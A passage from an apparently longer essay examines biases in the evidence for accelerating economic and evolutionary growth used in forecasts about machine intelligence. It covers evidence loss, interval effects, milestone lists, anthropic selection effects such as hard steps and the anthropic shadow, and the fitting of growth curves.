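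A single worldwide curve can also be wrong for a particular region, as Surovell and colleagues recognised. Contreras and Codding ran simulations based on the Coso Basin in the western United States, using data on the ages of its landforms. Corrections built from the local landforms were more accurate than either the worldwide curve or no correction. They also allow for a bias in the opposite direction. Archaeologists can date remains from the last thousand years in other ways, so they are less likely to use radiocarbon on them, which makes recent populations look smaller than they were.

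Researchers do not always apply Surovell's curve well. Capuzzo and colleagues compared it with their own counts of radiocarbon dates for 1800 to 800 BC. Because the two lines looked very different, they concluded that the loss of remains had not significantly affected their data. But real changes in population could produce that difference even if remains were being lost. On the curve, a constant population would leave 29 per cent more remains from 800 BC than from 1800 BC. If the count stayed level across that millennium, the population would therefore have fallen by 23 per cent.

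Gradual loss explains sudden jumps less well. Symbolic artefacts become much more common in the Old World some 40,000 to 45,000 years ago, and some archaeologists suspected that loss had hidden an earlier, gradual rise. Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2024), in *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago*, corrected for this loss and found that the peak remained, with no gradual rise before it. This is consistent with Surovell's curve, which would make finds from 40,000 years ago only 1.7 times as common as finds from 60,000 years ago. However, they think that research bias may explain much of the peak. *Game-Changing Innovations* also points out that gradual change may look like a series of sudden steps when it leaves few traces, which makes it harder to infer separate growth modes from archaeological finds.

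Another remedy is to discard data until every period contributes equally. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* does this for dated archaeological layers in Africa, whose number rises markedly towards the present. The rise probably reflects more occupation, better survival, and radiocarbon dating's limit of about 50,000 years. Equal sampling keeps the uneven record from biasing conclusions about which environments people lived in, but it can't help a forecaster because it removes all information about how many people there were.

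This loss biases the radiocarbon counts that might have provided an independent check on Kremer's series. Even a population of constant size would produce an uncorrected count that rises ever faster, so such a count is poor evidence of accelerating growth. The loss does not directly bias Kremer's series, which is not a count of sites.

### Rates over short and long intervals

Geologists calculate how fast sediment builds up by dividing its thickness by the time it took to form. In 1981 Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 such rates, according to *sediment accumulation rates and bias the sadler effect* (2007), a post on the geology blog Clastic Detritus. The rates varied by at least 11 powers of ten, and the average fell systematically as the time span grew, mainly because sediment arrives in bursts. Suppose a flood leaves ten centimetres of mud in a day and no more arrives for a century.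 The rate is about 36 metres a year measured over the day, but one millimetre a year measured over the century. Geologists can often measure recent layers over short spans but old ones only over long spans, so sediment can seem to build up faster towards the present.

The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich described the same pattern for living things in 1983. *Fluctuating selection* gives the simplest form of his rule, which is that measured rates of evolution are roughly inversely proportional to the measurement interval. The total change between two dates is then about the same however far apart they are, as expected if a trait mostly fluctuates around a nearly constant value.

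How strongly the rate depends on the interval is a clue to the kind of change. Gingerich (2022) distinguishes three patterns in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*. If a trait moves steadily in one direction, the rate is the same over any interval. If it wanders at random, the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the interval. If it stays near a fixed value, the rate is inversely proportional to the interval itself.

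Random wandering, or a random walk, is the easiest to work through. Let a population rise or fall by 1 per cent each year at random. Its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of years, because many of the rises and falls cancel. After 10 years it is typically about 3.2 per cent away, a rate of 0.32 per cent a year. After 100,000 years the typical distance is 100 times as great on a logarithmic scale, but the time is 10,000 times as long, so the rate is only 0.0032 per cent a year. The same process looks 100 times as fast over the short interval. Now add steady growth of 0.04 per cent a year to the random movements:

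| Length of interval | Typical rate due to random movements, ignoring sign (% a year) | Average growth rate over many intervals, counting falls as negative (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 years | 0.032 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0032 | 0.04 |

Measuring growth over shorter intervals makes the fluctuations larger but doesn't change the average rate if declines count as negative. For example, the average of the logarithmic growth rates for ten successive centuries equals the rate over the whole thousand years. The bias appears when researchers ignore the sign of a change or compare the fastest recent decade with an ancient average.

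Studies of how fast things change normally ignore whether the change is an increase or a decrease. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) collects 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts such as arrowheads, pots and clay pipes, and treats growth and shrinkage alike. The rates were inversely proportional to the measurement interval raised to the power of about 0.6, so an artefact seems to change about 16 times as fast when measured over 10 years as over 1,000. Older finds are usually measured over longer intervals, and Perreault concludes that this at least partly explains why material culture seems to change faster in more recent periods.

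Correcting for the interval can also make an acceleration larger. Perreault also compared the artefacts with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. On a simple average, the artefacts changed only about one and a half times as fast. Over the same interval of 1,000 years, however, a typical artefact dimension changed by 42 per cent and a typical animal dimension by 6 per cent. The correction therefore strengthens the case that culture sped up change, which is a step in the longest versions of the historical argument.

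Measurement error can produce a similar illusion. The error can be as large over a short interval as over a long one, so dividing it by a short interval gives a high rate. O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested this on five biological datasets by randomly shuffling the amounts of change among the time intervals. The shuffled data showed nearly the same rise in rates towards the present as the real data. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, their model explained 86.9 per cent of the variation in the real data and an average of 85.6 per cent in the shuffled data.

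Population tables have the same uneven spacing. Kremer's early entries are hundreds of thousands of years apart, and his last ones only a decade or so. An error of 10 per cent in one figure changes the growth rate by about 1 per cent a year over a decade, but by only 0.001 per cent a year over 10,000 years. Uneven spacing can't explain the modern acceleration, though, because errors push growth rates down as often as up, and the most closely spaced figures are also the most accurate. Chance isn't a good explanation either. If the underlying growth rate had stayed at 0.05 per cent a year, random movements that lifted actual growth to 0.3 per cent from 1500 to 1900 would have had to leave the world with 2.7 times as many people as steady growth would have produced. Growth then rose much further in the twentieth century.

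The interval over which growth is averaged matters more for the idea of a slow foraging mode. A group of foragers that grew by 0.5 per cent a year would be 12 times as large after 500 years. If disease or cold then killed most of them, the growth and the collapse would barely affect an average taken over 100,000 years. A low average growth rate therefore doesn't show that foragers could only grow slowly.

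Hanson's oldest mode, the growth of animal brains, has a similar difficulty. Gingerich combined 14 studies covering 233 skulls from the human lineage over 3.2 million years. From one generation to the next, brain size typically changed more than a thousand times as fast as it did over the whole period. Growth was also uneven. Brain size changed little until 2 million years ago, grew for half a million years, paused for about 800,000 years, and grew again from 700,000 years ago. At Gingerich's fitted rate for the whole period, brain size doubled about every 1.7 million years, while Hanson's doubling time for the largest animal brains is 34 million years. This twentyfold difference doesn't by itself show that growth accelerated, because the first figure covers 3 million years and the second about 550 million, and researchers study the human lineage in such detail because its brains grew so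 large.

For random movements, *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* recommends measuring the variance of change per unit of time, which in a random walk is the same over any interval. Forecasters need a measure of this kind if they want to know whether history has become more eventful, rather than whether the economy has grown faster.

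### Lists of milestones

Some writers base their case for acceleration on events rather than quantities. The best known is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecasts runaway technological change. Kurzweil plots major events in the history of life and technology on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to a few years.

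Some of the data came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) describes how he used thirteen sources to draw up 28 "canonical" milestones, most of them clusters of events. He then assumed that all 28 were about equally important and calculated how the complexity of the universe changed from one to the next. If recent milestones are less important than older ones, that assumption makes change look faster than it was.

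The obvious objection is that people know more about recent events and care more about them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes it precise in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. Perhaps both individuals and societies give equal amounts of memory to intervals that double in length as they go back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would then get as much space in the history books as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago. (He also suggests a steeper rule, under which the space for everything older than a given age halves whenever that age doubles.)

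Suppose a compiler follows the first rule and lists one event for each doubling of age. An event eight lifetimes ago is followed by one four lifetimes ago, then by one two lifetimes ago. Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it, so the events fall on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever the true pace of history. It takes 28 doublings to get from 50 years ago back to the beginning of the universe, so the list would be about as long as Modis's. A compiler in AD 1000 who followed the same rule would have seen events speeding up towards AD 1000. Schmidhuber suggests that this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets who think the end is near.

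The axes help to hide the problem by making a rough pattern look like a law. The gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age, since the next event has already happened, so no point can lie above the diagonal. On a scale that covers ten powers of ten, a gap of one tenth of the event's age also looks much like a gap of nine tenths. The slope itself comes from including many more recent events than old ones, since events spaced evenly through time would give a flat line.

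Kurzweil's graphs draw on lists by many different compilers, which is a good answer to the charge that one author picked the events to suit a theory. But it doesn't address Schmidhuber's objection, because the compilers all lived at about the same time and would have forgotten the same things.

Modis addresses the objection more directly in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He grants that it has some truth but makes three replies. First, the importance of a handful of truly great milestones is likely to survive even 700,000 years. Second, his forecasts depend mostly on the six latest milestones, which fall within so short a period that people are unlikely to have forgotten another of comparable importance. Third, people are unlikely to have missed a recent milestone, since they recognised the importance of most of them at once.

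The first reply has some force for changes such as farming, which altered the landscape and people's bones. It is weaker for inventions in speech, social organisation or the use of wood and fibre, which might have been just as important but left almost no trace. The second reply defends the forecast without most of its history, but a trend that depends on six recent events is no longer an argument from deep history. The third reply addresses the wrong mistake. The worry about recent decades is that compilers include too many events, some of which will look minor in a thousand years, and recognising events immediately does not prevent this.

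Historians could test the objection by examining lists of great events written in earlier centuries. If the gaps between events in those lists also shrink towards the compiler's own time, memory is probably responsible for much of the pattern. If lists from 1700 show no acceleration towards 1700 while modern lists show acceleration towards 2000, the acceleration is more likely to be real. Until someone runs this test, a milestone graph adds very little to the population and output figures.

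### Choosing cases by how they turned out

Hindsight also shapes the shortest list in these arguments, which contains only farming and steam-powered industry. Forecasters remember these two because growth rose after them. Writing, printing and many other inventions changed how people lived and thought without any clear jump in world economic growth. An estimate of how often major inventions raise the growth rate has to include them too.

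The same applies to conquests, which some writers use as an analogy for AI. Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru overthrew empires with a few hundred Spaniards and many local allies. Other expeditions of the time had similar weapons but failed. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón's colony on the Atlantic coast of North America collapsed within months in 1526. Pánfilo de Narváez led roughly 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Pizarro turned back twice before he succeeded.

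| Cases counted | Cases with the dramatic outcome | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and steam | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| The same, with writing and printing | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The same, with bronze, iron, electricity and the computer as well | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Cortés and Pizarro's successful expeditions | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| The same, with Ayllón, Narváez and Pizarro's two earlier attempts | 2 of 6 | 33% |

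The base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. In the table it falls from 100 to 25 per cent, although the facts about farming and steam stay the same. None of these percentages is a serious estimate. A critic could push the figure close to zero by adding inventions like the bicycle and the zip fastener, which would be as arbitrary as stopping at two cases. To avoid both errors, a forecaster has to choose cases by features visible beforehand, such as how many kinds of work an invention could be used for, and only then look at what happened to growth.

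The zeros in such a table are also less certain than they look. Population estimates for the third and second millennia BC are so poor that growth could have doubled after writing or bronze spread without the estimates showing it. The evidence that electricity and the computer did not lift growth far above its usual rate is much better, because economists have reasonable output figures for that period.

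Hanson can fairly reply that he never asks how often inventions raise growth. Leaving out writing and printing does not bias his estimate of the next jump, since any effect they had is already in the output figures he uses. The missing cases matter when somebody names machine intelligence as the cause of the next jump. The earlier jumps may indicate how large another would be, but not how likely machine intelligence is to cause it. To estimate that likelihood, a forecaster needs either the full list of inventions or a reason why machine intelligence differs from most of them.

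## How the existence of observers biases the evidence

The second premise also requires human history as a whole to be typical of such histories. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because nobody can observe a history that produces no observers. This differs from the loss of evidence. When a river washes away a settlement, it destroys evidence that archaeologists could have found, and they can estimate how much has gone. If the human line had died out a million years ago, there would be no archaeologists to study what it left behind. Even a complete and accurate record can therefore mislead, because it comes from one of the histories that went well enough for somebody to study it.

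This effect could undermine two arguments about machine intelligence. The first is that engineers can build intelligent machines because evolution produced intelligent humans. The second is that humanity will survive machine intelligence because it survived earlier technologies.

### Evolution as evidence that engineers can succeed

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought brains showed the same for intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers reasoned similarly and concluded that people could probably produce human-level AI before long.

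*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates a loose version of this argument from a strict one. In the loose version, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the strict version, engineers repeat evolution itself on fast computers.

Repeating evolution on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10^25. They estimate that simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Computing power was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would barely have reached the low end of the range. Engineers could greatly reduce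 the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, which evolution did not do, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

The loose version avoids this calculation, but it requires an independent reason to think that engineers can solve what evolution solved. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone with enough confidence in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument.

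Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard for evolution to produce. But it may have been, and Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, a computer would have to repeat the whole process about a trillion times, which adds another 12 orders of magnitude to the computation required.

### One planet in ten or one in a trillion

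Suppose that life exists on a million billion planets (10^15), and that intelligence arises either on 1 in 10 of them or on 1 in a trillion. A person who has no idea which is true gives each hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent. She then considers the fact that intelligence arose on Earth.

| | 1 planet in 10 | 1 planet in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with intelligent life | 100 trillion | 1,000 |
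| Share of civilisations whose own planet produced intelligence | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under the self-sampling assumption | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after adding the self-indication assumption | nearly 100% | 1 in 100 billion |

On either hypothesis, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence arose, so the fact that it arose here doesn't seem to help in choosing between them. This argument assumes that the universe is large. If only a million planets had life, the chance that intelligence arose on at least one of them would be about one in a million on the second hypothesis, and the existence of any observers would be strong evidence against it.

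The last two rows of the table come from rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some suitable group. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, their own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Someone who uses only the self-sampling assumption starts with even odds. If she learns she is in one of the first ten rooms, she concludes that heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads and only one person in a hundred after tails. Someone who adds the self-indication assumption starts by thinking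 tails is 100 times as likely, since it creates 100 times as many people, and learning that she is in one of the first ten rooms brings her back to even odds.

In the planet example, the self-sampling assumption does not change the odds, provided that the group contains only intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds in favour of easy evolution by 100 billion, because easy evolution would produce 100 billion times as many civilisations. Ignoring selection effects and treating the Earth as a planet picked at random gives the same factor, since 1 in 10 divided by 1 in a trillion is 100 billion. The self-indication assumption therefore restores the original argument almost completely.

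The rule's strength is also the main reason to distrust it. Shulman and Bostrom consider a more extreme case, the hypothesis that intelligence arises on one planet in 10^1000. Even if all other evidence made this hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, a follower of the rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. The rule also makes its followers certain that there are infinitely many observers like them, as long as they initially gave that any probability above zero.

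Some observations weaken the conclusion, because the self-indication assumption counts only observers whose experience matches ours. We live on an old planet and see no sign of other civilisations, and few civilisations would do so if intelligence arose quickly and everywhere. The assumption therefore allows intelligence to be some powers of ten rarer than once per solar system, though not so rare that its appearance on Earth would be extremely improbable.

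### Abilities that evolved more than once

Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. People who reject the self-indication assumption can still learn from things that observers did not need in order to exist. Humans would be here whether or not bats had evolved echolocation, so finding it on Earth is evidence about how easily it evolves. Suppose echolocation evolves either on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them. Finding it here multiplies the odds of the second possibility by 100.

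Intelligence outside the human line is evidence of the same sort. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which last shared an ancestor with us about 100 million years ago, are another case. Complex learning and tool use evolved several times from the same starting point, so their evolution probably did not need extraordinary luck.

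What came before these animals' common ancestor is less certain. They all inherited a nervous system from it, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all eyes use proteins and regulatory genes present in a shared ancestor, and the same could be true of good brains.

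Crows and octopuses don't show how hard it was for evolution to get from abilities like theirs to human intelligence. No other living species has anything like human abilities, but this isn't strong evidence that such abilities are hard to evolve, because the first species to develop technology may prevent a second from appearing. The brains of crows and octopuses may also work in ways that evolution could not easily have extended. Shulman and Bostrom compare them with chess programs, which beat people at chess but are not easy to adapt to other tasks. This uncertainty matters most to engineers, because the work left to them, once they skip steps such as the evolution of cells, includes getting beyond the abilities of a crow.

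### Hard steps and the dates of evolution

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter inferred that intelligence is rare from the fact that humans evolved after a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime had passed. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it typically took about as long as a planet stays habitable, that would be a coincidence, because the pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of the Sun. But if it typically takes far longer, nearly all planets become uninhabitable before it evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late, as it did on Earth.

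In Hanson's model, intelligence requires a series of hard steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable. If a planet has completed them all, the dates of the steps don't show how hard each one was. Hanson illustrated this with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open, and we hear only about successes. In one successful case he gives, the two easy locks take 18 seconds and 5 minutes, and the three hard ones take 15, 17 and 19 minutes. In a successful case, even a lock that took a million years on average would have an opening time similar to those of the three hard locks.

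The reason is that a very unlikely event with a constant chance of happening is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the period. The dates of n hard steps are therefore like n random points on a line, and on average such points divide the line into n + 1 equal parts. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected date of step m as

m × T / (n + 1)

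where T is the planet's habitable lifetime. With four steps and 5.6 billion years, the average dates are 1.1, 2.2, 3.4 and 4.5 billion years after the planet formed. A single planet can depart a good deal from these averages.

The time the Earth has left limits the number of steps. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so about 80 per cent of its total time has passed. The chance that n random points on a line all fall within its first 80 per cent is 0.8^n.

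| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing this early, given success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Selection therefore can't have hidden hundreds of lucky steps spread over the whole of evolution. It is also unlikely to have hidden several in the recent past. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6 million years ago. If humans have just completed the last of four hard steps, the chance that any of the other three also happened since that split is about 0.4 per cent.

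However, the model limits only the number of hard steps. The dates would look the same even if a single step between apes and humans succeeded on only one planet in a trillion. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that the dates can't reveal evolutionary dead ends. Suppose the first kind of nervous system to evolve always takes over, and only a rare kind can develop into human intelligence. Most planets would then never produce human intelligence, but those that did would have an ordinary timetable.

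### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether the model is needed. They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest, as Carter's model predicts. But Mills and colleagues offer another explanation for the events' uniqueness and dates.

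Biologists regard such events as improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But a second lineage may have evolved the same ability and died out without leaving a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants and algae did, and biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have recognised them as a second case of acquiring such structures. Alternatively, the first lineage to evolve an ability may have prevented others from evolving it.

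Mills and colleagues explain the dates by environmental conditions. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed. Humans may have come late because the air was unsuitable earlier, even if something like them was always likely to evolve. Mills and colleagues claim only to have produced a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

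Watson keeps the model but accepts that conditions on Earth caused delays. After photosynthesis began to release oxygen, the gas took about half a billion years to build up in the atmosphere. After complex cells appeared, it took another billion years or more for conditions to suit large animals. Adding 1.5 billion years during which no further step could occur reduces the best fit from four hard steps to between two and three.

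Astronomers may be able to test part of this by looking for oxygen on planets around other stars. If photosynthesis was a hard step, Watson expects them to find almost no planets with an atmosphere like ours. But the answer would matter little to engineers, who need to know how hard it was to get from clever animals to people. Watson also disagrees with Mills and colleagues about that. He thinks the human combination of abilities was unlikely, because he sees no reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues reply that tool use, problem-solving and social learning all exist in other animals, and that humans may have displaced relatives with similar abilities.

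If Mills and colleagues are right, the evolutionary argument becomes somewhat stronger. The late arrival of humans would no longer suggest that intelligence is rare, although their account wouldn't show that intelligence is common. Much of evolution's four billion years would also have passed while oxygen built up, a delay that engineers don't face.

### Survival as evidence of safety

The second argument is that humanity will probably survive machine intelligence because it has survived every earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. An obvious reply is that anyone able to examine the record would find that humanity had survived, because extinction would have left nobody to examine it.

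Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this reply for natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe because they contain a fatal catastrophe. They argue that scientists systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers when they estimate it from past frequencies.

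In their example, an eruption happens in any given period with probability 1/2, and humanity survives an eruption with probability 1/10. Out of 2,000 inhabited planets, 1,000 would then have an eruption, and the inhabitants of 100 of those would survive. The other 1,000 would have no eruption. Only 100 of the 1,100 planets that still have inhabitants, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their records. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

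Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but denies that survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5. The calculation starts from a known rate and works out what survivors would see, but survivors have to infer the rate from what they see. They also know that they survived, which would be very unlikely if the rate were high.

Suppose again that humanity survives one eruption in ten, and that people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions. Survivors would expect exactly this record if the true rate were 1/2 per period. The table compares that rate with the observed rate of 1/11.

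| | True rate 1/2 | True rate 1/11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 22 periods | 2 in a million | 15% | 1/11, by 79,000 to 1 |
| Chance of two eruptions in the record, given survival | 28% | 1.9% | 1/2, by 15 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 6 in 10 million | 0.28% | 1/11, by about 5,150 to 1 |

The argument for the anthropic shadow uses the second row but omits the first. Together, the two rows favour the observed rate by the same odds as if a coin had landed heads twice in 22 tosses. The deadliness of eruptions does not affect the comparison, because the chance of surviving two of them is 1 in 100 whatever the rate.

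Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that survival shouldn't count as evidence, because observers were bound to find that they had survived. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who is in no danger and studies the Earth from a distance. The Martian should clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts differs only in knowing that she is the human and not the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason for that to change her estimate of the eruption rate. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) had already argued that risk estimates shouldn't be adjusted for the effect, but called this conclusion extremely uncertain.

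Thomas's answer need not conflict with what the self-sampling assumption implied about life on other planets, because a planet where everyone dies in the tenth period still had observers for nine, while a planet where intelligence never arises has none. If a person reasons as a random member of everyone who ever lives, finding herself as late as the twenty-second period is good evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. The shadow returns if both there are so many planets that some survive whatever the rate and she compares herself only with people who live as late as she does. Then everyone in the group has survived, and only the second row of the table counts. Thomas avoids these choices by holding that people should match their expectations to known chances in ordinary cases, whatever follows for stranger ones. He expects this to be one of the points critics dispute.

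If Thomas is right, past survival is evidence, but its strength depends on how much danger there has been. The record for natural risks is long. Thomas discusses an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, based on the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000.

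The record for technology is much shorter. Suppose, generously, that ten earlier technologies could have killed everyone and that each carried the same risk. If that risk was 20 per cent, humanity had an 11 per cent chance of surviving all ten, so survival is fair evidence against a risk that high. If it was 5 per cent, the chance was 60 per cent, so survival is only weak evidence against it. If nuclear weapons were the only such technology, even a 20 per cent risk would have left an 80 per cent chance of survival. The argument also assumes that machine intelligence is no more dangerous than these earlier technologies.

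### Effects on the growth record

Observation selection matters most for events that had to happen for observers to exist. In the growth record, these include the survival of early humans. No living person can descend from a line that died out, so our ancestors' average growth rate was probably higher than the average for all the early human groups that might have had descendants. This is another reason, besides the poor data, to be cautious about the foraging mode.

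A society needs a food surplus to support economists, so economists would probably find something like farming in their past even if it had required extraordinary luck. But people began farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that it didn't require such luck. This is the same kind of evidence as the intelligence of octopuses and crows, and it has a similar weakness, since those places all shared the milder climate that followed the last ice age.

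This bias barely affects the evidence for the modern acceleration. Thomas Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, before most of the acceleration had happened, so people could exist and study growth without an industrial world. The self-indication assumption would not make much difference either. Faster growth from 1500 to 1900 left the world with about 2.7 times as many people as steady growth would have, so the assumption would favour the faster history by only that factor, compared with 100 billion in the planet example. For the twentieth century, economists also have censuses and production statistics, so they do not have to infer growth from their own existence.

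## Several curves that fit the same history

The third premise is that the figures show one particular pattern. A forecaster with accurate figures and a fair sample would still have to choose which curve to fit, and two curves that lie close together for twelve thousand years can diverge within a century.

### Four descriptions of the record

Kremer and Roodman describe the record as a hyperbola, and Hanson describes it as a few exponential modes. Garfinkel considers two more descriptions in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and the debate that followed it. In the first, growth was slow throughout the farming era and showed no lasting tendency to speed up until a single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. In the second, growth in each era surged and collapsed irregularly below a rough maximum rate, which was lowest for foragers, higher for farmers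 and highest for industrial societies. Garfinkel thinks the second is the most likely alternative to a hyperbola.

| Description | Growth from early farming to 1500 | Further acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| One hyperbola | Speeds up as the economy gets larger | Expected, with today's steady growth as a temporary departure |
| A few exponential modes | Steady, at the farming rate | Possible, but the fitted curve gives no date |
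| A single transition | Slow, with no clear trend | No pattern to extend |
| Irregular growth under a ceiling that rose | Surges and collapses below a maximum rate | Depends on whether something raises the ceiling again |

A single transition could even lead to a slowdown. One participant in the debate argues that the supply of transformative inventions is limited and that people found most of them in the last 200 years. If so, growth would fall towards zero, and the whole record would form an S-curve.

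All four descriptions allow for slow growth in the farming era and fast growth since 1800. They differ mainly on the thousands of years before 1500, for which the population figures are too poor to show which description is right.

### What a close fit can show

Roodman pointed out in the debate that any curve fits any history if nobody specifies how the errors should behave. Write the record as

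y = f(t) + e

where f is the proposed curve, t is the date, and e is the error, the gap between the curve and the figure. The curve could be the outline of the Manhattan skyline, and e would still make up the difference exactly. The claim becomes testable only when its author makes assumptions about e. Researchers usually assume that the errors average zero and are independent, so that knowing one of them doesn't help to predict the next.

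Roodman's example is an S-curve for world population that levels off in 1950. If it stays at that year's population of 2.5 billion, it is too low by 0.5 billion in 1960, and the error grows every decade until it reaches 4.3 billion in 2010. If the errors in these six decades were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all six would be too low would be 1 in 64. The chance that each would also be larger than the one before would be 1 in 46,000. This S-curve might look like a good fit on a graph that starts in 10,000 BC, but the pattern in its errors shows that it has the wrong shape.

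A curve can also fit well because it has many parameters, the numbers a researcher can adjust to improve the fit. A curve with as many parameters as there are figures can pass through every figure and still be useless for prediction. Christiano explained why extra parameters count against a curve. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a hyperbola and a series of three exponentials are equally probable. The series has more parameters, so she has to divide its probability among many more combinations of values. If each extra parameter could take ten noticeably different values, five extra parameters would make any one combination 100,000 times less probable at the start, and the series would have to fit the figures better to make up for that.

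### Kremer's regression

Kremer tested his theory with a regression, which measures how well one quantity predicts another. He calculated the average growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates in his population table and compared it with the population at the earlier date. According to Roodman, Kremer's estimate of B was 1.22 for the data up to 1960, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.11. That is well above zero and close to the value of 1 that his first model implies.

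Garfinkel objects that a single jump in the growth rate would also produce a positive B. Suppose population grows at a steady 0.05 per cent a year while it averages 200 million, and at a steady 1 per cent while it averages 2 billion. The growth rate is then 20 times as high when population is 10 times as large, so a curve through these two points has B = ln 20 / ln 10, or about 1.3. This is close to Kremer's estimate, although the growth rate never rose within either period.

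Roodman answers that the errors would reveal the jump. In this example, the fitted curve would predict rising growth throughout the slow period, so it would be too low at the start and too high at the end. Kremer checked whether his errors were independent, which almost nobody else in this field has done. Roodman therefore thinks Garfinkel went too far when he wrote that the regression shows only that growth has increased.

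### Hanson's fitting errors

Hanson fitted several curves to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BC. He chose the parameters that gave the smallest squared errors in the logarithm of output. The average error was 1.8 per cent for a sum of four exponentials and 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. These percentages are useful mainly for comparing the curves, since the output estimates are much less accurate than that.

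The four exponentials have eight parameters, a level and a growth rate for each, while a hyperbola has at most three. With ten possible values per parameter, the five extra parameters reduce the exponentials' relative likelihood by a factor of 100,000. But their errors are less than a fifth as large as the hyperbola's, which more than makes up for this. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each figure makes the exponentials about 5.6 times as likely relative to the hyperbola, so seven figures would be enough.

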